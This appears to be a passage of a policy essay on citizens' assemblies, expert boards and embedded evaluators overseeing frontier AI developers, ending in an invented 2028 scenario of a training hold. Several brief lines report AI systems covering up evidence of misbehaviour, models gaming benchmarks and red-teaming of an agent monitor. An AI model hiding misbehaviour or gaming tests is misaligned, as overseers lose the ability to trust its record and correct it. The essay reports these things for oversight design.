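The natural expert body for these assemblies is the UN's scientific panel, which already presents its report to the Dialogue and gives updates up to twice a year. Nothing would make developers comply, because the Dialogue can't bind them either. The campaign's weakest point is that it relies on governments to listen, when their submissions ranked safety lower than those of most other groups. Governments could start by promising to answer the assemblies' recommendations in writing before the following Dialogue. A government that refused even this would be unlikely to give assemblies real power.

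### Landemore's three tiers

In her essay reviewing the company experiments, Landemore proposes a global constitution for AI, which the public would write in three stages. She would have preferred to begin with assemblies in as many countries as possible and end with a global one, but now worries that there may not be time. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had called for something similar to her preferred approach.

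1. AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. A draft could be ready within months, with results broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People would deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries would hold assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a final global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore suggests the UN as convener.

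This order means a draft exists if time runs out. It could also give that draft an unearned advantage, since later participants would start from a text that models had written on behalf of the companies. Landemore admits that the users wouldn't represent humanity and that outsiders couldn't easily trace how a model turned users' answers into a draft. She suggests having several models debate the text, which would leave a record, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

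Landemore names no expert body. This matters less for a constitution about what AI is for than it would for a safety limit, but someone would still have to check whether models followed it. Compliance would depend on reputation. She compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court enforces it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips.

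The threat about chips is the weakest part. The main designers of AI chips are in the United States, so the country has little to fear from a coalition it declines to join. A coalition that included Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them, would have more leverage. But both depend on the United States for security, so they would be taking a considerable risk for a nonbinding document.

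### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) took up the harder question of how fast developers should go. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. The paper starts from the fact that several developers say they want to slow down, yet the race continues because each company fears its rivals, and Washington and Beijing fear each other. American companies and officials use the fear of China to argue against binding rules at home.

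Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does best by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only when he doubts the others, so the hunters need assurance more than coercion.

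An agreement to slow down is more attractive when each developer is confident that the others will comply. Suppose six developers agree to slow down, and each believes that every other developer is 90% likely to keep its word. If they decide independently, the chance that all five others comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a broken agreement leaves the developers that kept it with nothing, slowing down is worthwhile only if the shared benefit is at least 1.7 times what a company could gain by racing. If monitoring raises each developer's reliability to 99%, the chance rises to 95%, and the benefit needs to be only 1.05 times the gain from racing.

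Whether this is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think racing is. Suppose a country that races while its rivals hold back gains 1.5 times as much as it would from a shared slowdown, unless racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. Racing is then the better choice if the country thinks the chance of catastrophe is below one in three. Such a country would have reason to race even if it could see its rivals keeping their promises, so an agreement would need penalties as well as monitoring. According to Eunews, President Trump dismissed the developers' warnings as exaggerated, which suggests his government is closer to that position. Better evidence about the danger might change countries' incentives more than better monitoring would.

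Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators with employee-like access could provide the verification. But if developers hire the evaluators and define the thresholds, rival companies won't trust their reports, and rival governments are even less likely to. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

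The assembly would still need evaluators, since residents drawn by lot can't inspect a training run. It would be better at setting a pace for development in advance and judging afterwards whether companies had kept to it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, recommends assemblies for both kinds of task. The evaluators would monitor companies in between, so they should answer to the assembly, which should choose them and pay them with money the developers can't withdraw.

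Developers would comply mainly because they want an agreement that others also keep. That could be enough for companies that already want to slow down, but not for two rival governments. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government is unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI, since it objected even to a scientific panel with no power. Equal numbers of Americans and Chinese might be more acceptable to both governments, but then the assembly would look more like a negotiation between two countries than a sample of humanity.

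### A council that chooses constitutions

The proposal with the most practical means of enforcement is also the most national in scope. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms. After a three-month course on AI, the council would select three model constitutions. Developers, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train its model on one of the three.

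Developers could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects large private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. OpenAI's blueprint also relies on government purchasing. It proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Congress could therefore attach both conditions to the same contracts. Purchasing rules have less effect on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, and developers could still sell models trained on other constitutions.

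CAISI, as the expert body, would help prepare the course, check the submissions for gaps and undue risks, and evaluate how models behaved under each constitution. If AI capabilities changed, it could call the council back and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices, which avoids the problem of Britain's Citizens Council, which lost its influence when nobody called a meeting. But CAISI would influence what members learned, which options reached them and when they reconsidered, and industry experts would also help write the course. The council would need its own advisers and the right to reopen a question without being asked.

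The weakest part of the proposal is that each developer could choose among three constitutions. Developers would naturally pick the one that required them to change the least, so the most permissive of the three would become the minimum standard. If the council selected the constitution that Anthropic already uses, Anthropic would have nothing to change. Frazier presumably offers several to avoid imposing one set of values on the whole country, and that choice is worth keeping for matters such as tone or politics. The council could still require all three to meet a short list of conditions, such as a limit on how often a model fails to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Even then, developers could train and release any model they didn't want to sell to the government.

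## Could an assembly cope with secret information and fast-moving AI?

Landemore's global assembly, Frazier's council and an elected committee would all face two practical problems. Developers keep much of the evidence about their models private, sometimes for good reasons, and the models can change a great deal while members are still hearing witnesses.

### What must stay secret, and from whom

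Developers want to hide their training methods, model designs and computing budgets from rivals. They need to hide security details, such as unfixed flaws and the defences around a model's weights, from criminals and foreign governments. Some biological test results are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because a transcript of a model correctly explaining how to make a pathogen is a set of instructions.

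Some of these secrets stay sensitive longer than others. A flaw stops being sensitive once engineers have repaired it, and a training method loses value as rivals catch up, but instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. A law could set dates for publishing old training methods and repaired flaws while keeping pathogen instructions secret indefinitely.

An assembly needs less secret information than one might expect. To judge whether a filter for biological requests stays within a limit, members need to know how many requests the testers sent, how many got through, who wrote them and what counted as a failure. None of that helps anyone make a weapon. Judging the filter gets harder when a developer claims that the tests were unrealistic, because someone acting for the public then has to read the actual requests.

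In Britain, politicians oversee the spy agencies through the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two houses of parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and parliament appoints them. They see highly classified material and can be prosecuted for revealing it.

Ministers can still refuse the committee some information, and the prime minister sees its reports first and can remove sensitive passages. In 2018 the committee cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government wouldn't let it question some of the officers involved. The prime minister received its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until July 2020, after an election. A committee on AI would need a legal deadline for publishing its findings, or a government could delay them until the model they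 covered was obsolete.

Ordinary people can keep secrets too. In the United States, a federal grand jury of 16 to 23 residents decides in private whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge somebody. Grand jurors can serve for 18 months, and a judge can punish any who reveal what happened. But they hear mostly the prosecutor's side, and they approve nearly every charge. Lay members who got all their secret evidence from an expert board could become just as quick to agree with it.

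Larger groups are also more likely to leak. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year, a committee of nine has about a 4% chance of at least one leak, and an assembly of 100 has about 39%. An assembly could instead choose five members by lot to read the secret file and tell the others whether the public summary is fair. Those five would probably need vetting, which tends to exclude people with debts or close relatives abroad, so the group would be less representative of the public.

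The least demanding arrangement is for an outsider to read the secret version of a document and certify the published one. METR (2025) did this for a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It compared the redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence, and concluded that, on balance, the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions.

Accountants apply settled rules when they certify a company's books, but AI evaluators have few such rules. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' private judgement. Evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned in training to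 do well on benchmarks. A certificate is therefore more trustworthy for a count of filter failures than for a general claim that a model is safe.

Outsiders who hold secrets also become targets for attackers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Embedded evaluators

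An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman did the same within hours, according to Landemore and Tang. In negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

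The companies announced their terms a month apart:

| | Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations on weaker terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and staff, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
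| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories, and METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable (Apollo's terms) |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |

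The Anthropic terms come mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the OpenAI terms from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the company and the assessors at length.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no developer could easily cut off its funding,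 but a developer could stop giving it access.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement later, but for now the strictest publication terms apply to the subject that outsiders are least able to check.

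OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo has six people there for four months. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose a refusal. An employee who wanted to report a hidden danger would know that OpenAI would probably hear about it first.

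OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. It has also given assessors some valuable access. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. But METR had asked for a broader survey, and Zvi points out that none of the four assignments tests whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which an oversight assembly would want to know above almost anything else.

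METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up is the best guide to what an assembly could learn through such access. The study was separate from the embedded team's project. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Part of the evidence was scores for unreleased models, so an assembly that saw only public models would have had a much weaker basis for this conclusion.

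However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, and therefore from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a cleared committee, whose members don't build models. Such a committee could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions if it had its own technical advisers.

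### How far models move while people deliberate

METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months they will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) if the trend continues:

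| Length of process | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A short suspension | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | South Korea's reactor panel | 1.8 times |
| 5 months | Cambridge's review board | 2.6 times |
| 9 months | France's climate convention, roughly | 5.7 times |

The best public models now reach 27 hours. Over a nine-month assembly, about 2.5 doublings would take them to around 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. By the final vote, the best models would be very different from those a witness described in the first session.

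The estimates are noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could hardly determine the upper limit of its ability. At a doubling every 3.6 months, an interval that wide covers more than a year of progress.

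Tests with checkable answers may also overstate what the models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' data on real work show far shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of around three hours instead of 27. But that rate had doubled from 23% in March, seven months earlier, so an assembly that took nine months would fall behind by either measure.

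Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only before the biggest jumps, so an assembly would also need ways to speed up its own work.

A standing panel is ready when something happens, without the months that organisers would otherwise spend on invitations, quotas and basic lessons. But lobbyists can learn who its members are, and members may lose their ordinary outlook, as NICE feared with its Citizens Council. Replacing half the members each year would limit both problems, though the new members would need training.

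If an assembly fixes limits in advance, like the ceiling in the delegation model, it can decide slowly while the board applies the decision quickly. But the test used to apply a limit can stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An assembly should therefore define the dangerous ability in words and require the board to replace a test before models reach the top of it. Because choosing a new test gives the board some control over the limit, the assembly would have to approve the replacement, perhaps after it had taken effect.

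If approvals expire automatically, someone has to review them again. Time horizons would grow 3.2-fold during a six-month approval, so a board might set an approval to lapse after six months or when the developer's newest model has twice the time horizon of the approved model, whichever comes first. As with a board's own powers, only permissions should expire.

AI can speed up some of an assembly's work. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists translation, plain-language summaries of technical documents and the sorting of thousands of comments. AI-assisted analysis helped officials in Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg also warns that AI summaries can describe a real split as agreement, drop minority views and favour the framing of the majority's language, and recommends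 returning each summary to the participants for correction. That uses up part of the time saved.

A consultation can involve a very large number of people without any deliberation, as Anthropic's interviews did. A panel judging a developer also shouldn't use AI software from that developer or a direct rival, which often rules out the strongest models. AI is most useful before the members meet and least useful for deciding whether a benefit is worth the danger.

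### An illustration: thirty days in March 2028

Governments already let one body act at once and make another confirm the action later. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, which lapse seven days after they go before parliament unless both houses approve them. This invented example illustrates how the same idea could work for AI.

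Suppose that in January 2028 an oversight assembly sets a limit on the hacking ability of AI models. Testers give each model in training 400 secret tasks that involve breaking into well-defended computer systems. If a model completes at least half of them without human help, its developer must stop training it until the developer shows that thieves couldn't steal the model's weights. The law lets an expert board order one hold of up to 30 days. A standing citizens' panel of 60 residents has already taken a course on AI, and a committee of elected members has clearance to see secret evidence.

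| Date in 2028 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | An embedded evaluator reports that a model completed 228 of the 400 tasks, or 57%. The developer, the board and the committee hear at the same time. |
| 2 March | 1 | The board orders a hold. The developer must stop training the model and using it internally, and must keep every saved copy. |
| 3–10 March | 2–9 | A second evaluator repeats the test with 400 new tasks. The developer submits its objections. |
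| 13–14 March | 12–13 | The cleared committee questions both evaluators, the board and the developer in private. |
| 15 March | 14 | The committee publishes a summary that explains every redaction. It can lift the hold by a two-thirds vote if the second test contradicts the first. |
| 18–19 March | 17–18 | The citizens' panel hears the evaluators, the developer and independent critics. Five members drawn by lot have read the secret file. |
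| 25–26 March | 24–25 | The panel deliberates and holds a secret ballot. |
| 31 March | 30 | If a majority has confirmed the hold, it continues for up to 90 more days while the developer improves its security. Otherwise it ends. |

The panel decides whether the danger justifies a longer delay, given what the developer has done about security since 1 March. It doesn't decide whether the model passed the limit. That measurement is fairly clear, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 57% or more only about 0.3% of the time. Four days of meetings come to about 32 hours, not far short of Snohomish County's 40, and these members would already know the basics.

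Such a system would have drawbacks. If the training run used 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days would cost $144 million. The developer could use the chips for other work, but a rival that kept going would meanwhile lengthen its models' time horizons by about a fifth. The public would also wait longer for the model's benefits. A hold would not protect copies of the model that already exist, so the developer should be allowed to keep its security staff working on them.

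Larger tests give far fewer false alarms. If a model's true success rate is 45%, below the 50% limit, a test with 100 tasks would still put it at 50% or more about 18% of the time. If evaluators ran ten such tests with new tasks during training, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. With 400 tasks, the chances are 2.5% for one test and about 23% for ten. The second test matters because two independent tests with 400 tasks would both give a false alarm less than once in 1,000 times. A typical false alarm would then end when the committee meets its deadline on 15 March, at a cost of about $67 million in idle chips.

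Somebody has to pay for these mistakes. American courts usually make a party seeking a restraining order put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, although the government is exempt. A public fund that compensated developers for false alarms would be fairer to them, but a board worried about the fund might hesitate to act on a real danger.

### If nobody reports the crossing

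Suppose the model passes the limit on 1 March and no report arrives. The developer might be hiding the result, or it might never have seen it. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that a gap in one of its biological and chemical safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If an evaluator took that long to notice that a model had passed a limit, time horizons would have grown about eightfold before the board could order a hold.

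Embedded evaluators would catch some of these failures. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But METR warned in October that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so evaluators who rely on a developer's records could miss a crossing even if the staff were honest.

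The law could require evaluators to run the test every two weeks, and the hold would begin automatically if a result didn't reach the board within three days of the due date. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing access or losing the data. But a software fault could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and testing every two weeks would take a lot of expert time. The rule also wouldn't help with a dangerous ability that the test doesn't cover, so staff need a protected way to contact the committee directly.

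### If the developer disputes the measurement

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set its threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models hadn't reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Cotra, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought after reading METR's later findings that a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration already appeared to have been crossed.

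Better data alone wouldn't settle this. METR's best estimate is a twofold speed-up, which is exactly at the limit if all of it counts. If only the 80% that METR attributes to AI counts, the speed-up is about 1.8 times and the company is just below the limit. The range of 1.3 to 3 times extends from below the limit to above it. An assembly that set a limit like this would have to say in advance what counts towards it and what to do when the range includes values on both sides.

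In the March example, suppose the model completes only 196 of 400 tasks, or 49%, in the second test. Its combined score on the two tests is 53%. A model exactly at the limit would score at least that high about 5% of the time. The developer says the model is within the limit, and also says the tasks were easier than real attacks. A full investigation might take eleven weeks, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, and so last until 17 May.

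The panel can't settle the technical dispute by 31 March, but it can decide whether to wait. Members would choose between extending the hold by seven weeks over what might be a measurement error and letting training continue on a model that might be able to break into well-defended systems. The assembly should settle in January how to combine the tests, so that nobody can pick the rule after seeing the scores. It should also let the hold keep running during a dispute. If an objection suspended the hold, every developer would object, and if it lengthened the hold, a developer with a valid complaint might keep quiet.

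### If the executive dismisses the board

Suppose the president fires the whole board on 9 March. After *Slaughter*, this would probably be lawful if the board is American and can order companies to stop work. If the hold is the board's own order, a new board could cancel it on 10 March, before the committee had questioned anyone.

The law could instead start the hold as soon as the evaluator reports a crossing, and let the board only refine its terms. Dismissing the board would then leave the hold in place, and the committee and panel would meet as planned. If officials prevented the panel from meeting, the hold would continue until it met, so nobody could end a hold by shutting down the panel that reviews it. This rule could punish a developer for a politician's conduct, so a court should be able to lift the hold after a fixed period. The rule would also offer little protection if the president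 declined to enforce the law or a majority in Congress repealed it.

If states could also enforce the hold, the public would still have some protection when the first enforcer failed to act. California has already sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI's proposed federal law would override state laws on these risks. State enforcement would also mean 50 enforcers, who could pursue a developer for reasons that have little to do with safety.

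A president might also have a good reason to override a hold. If a foreign government were attacking the country's power grid, a model that is good at hacking might be the best way to find the grid's weaknesses before the attackers do. The law could let the president use the model despite the hold after giving the cleared committee written reasons. The permission would lapse after 28 days unless Congress approved it, much like the British Treasury's power over interest rates. It should cover only the government's own use, since nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have them.
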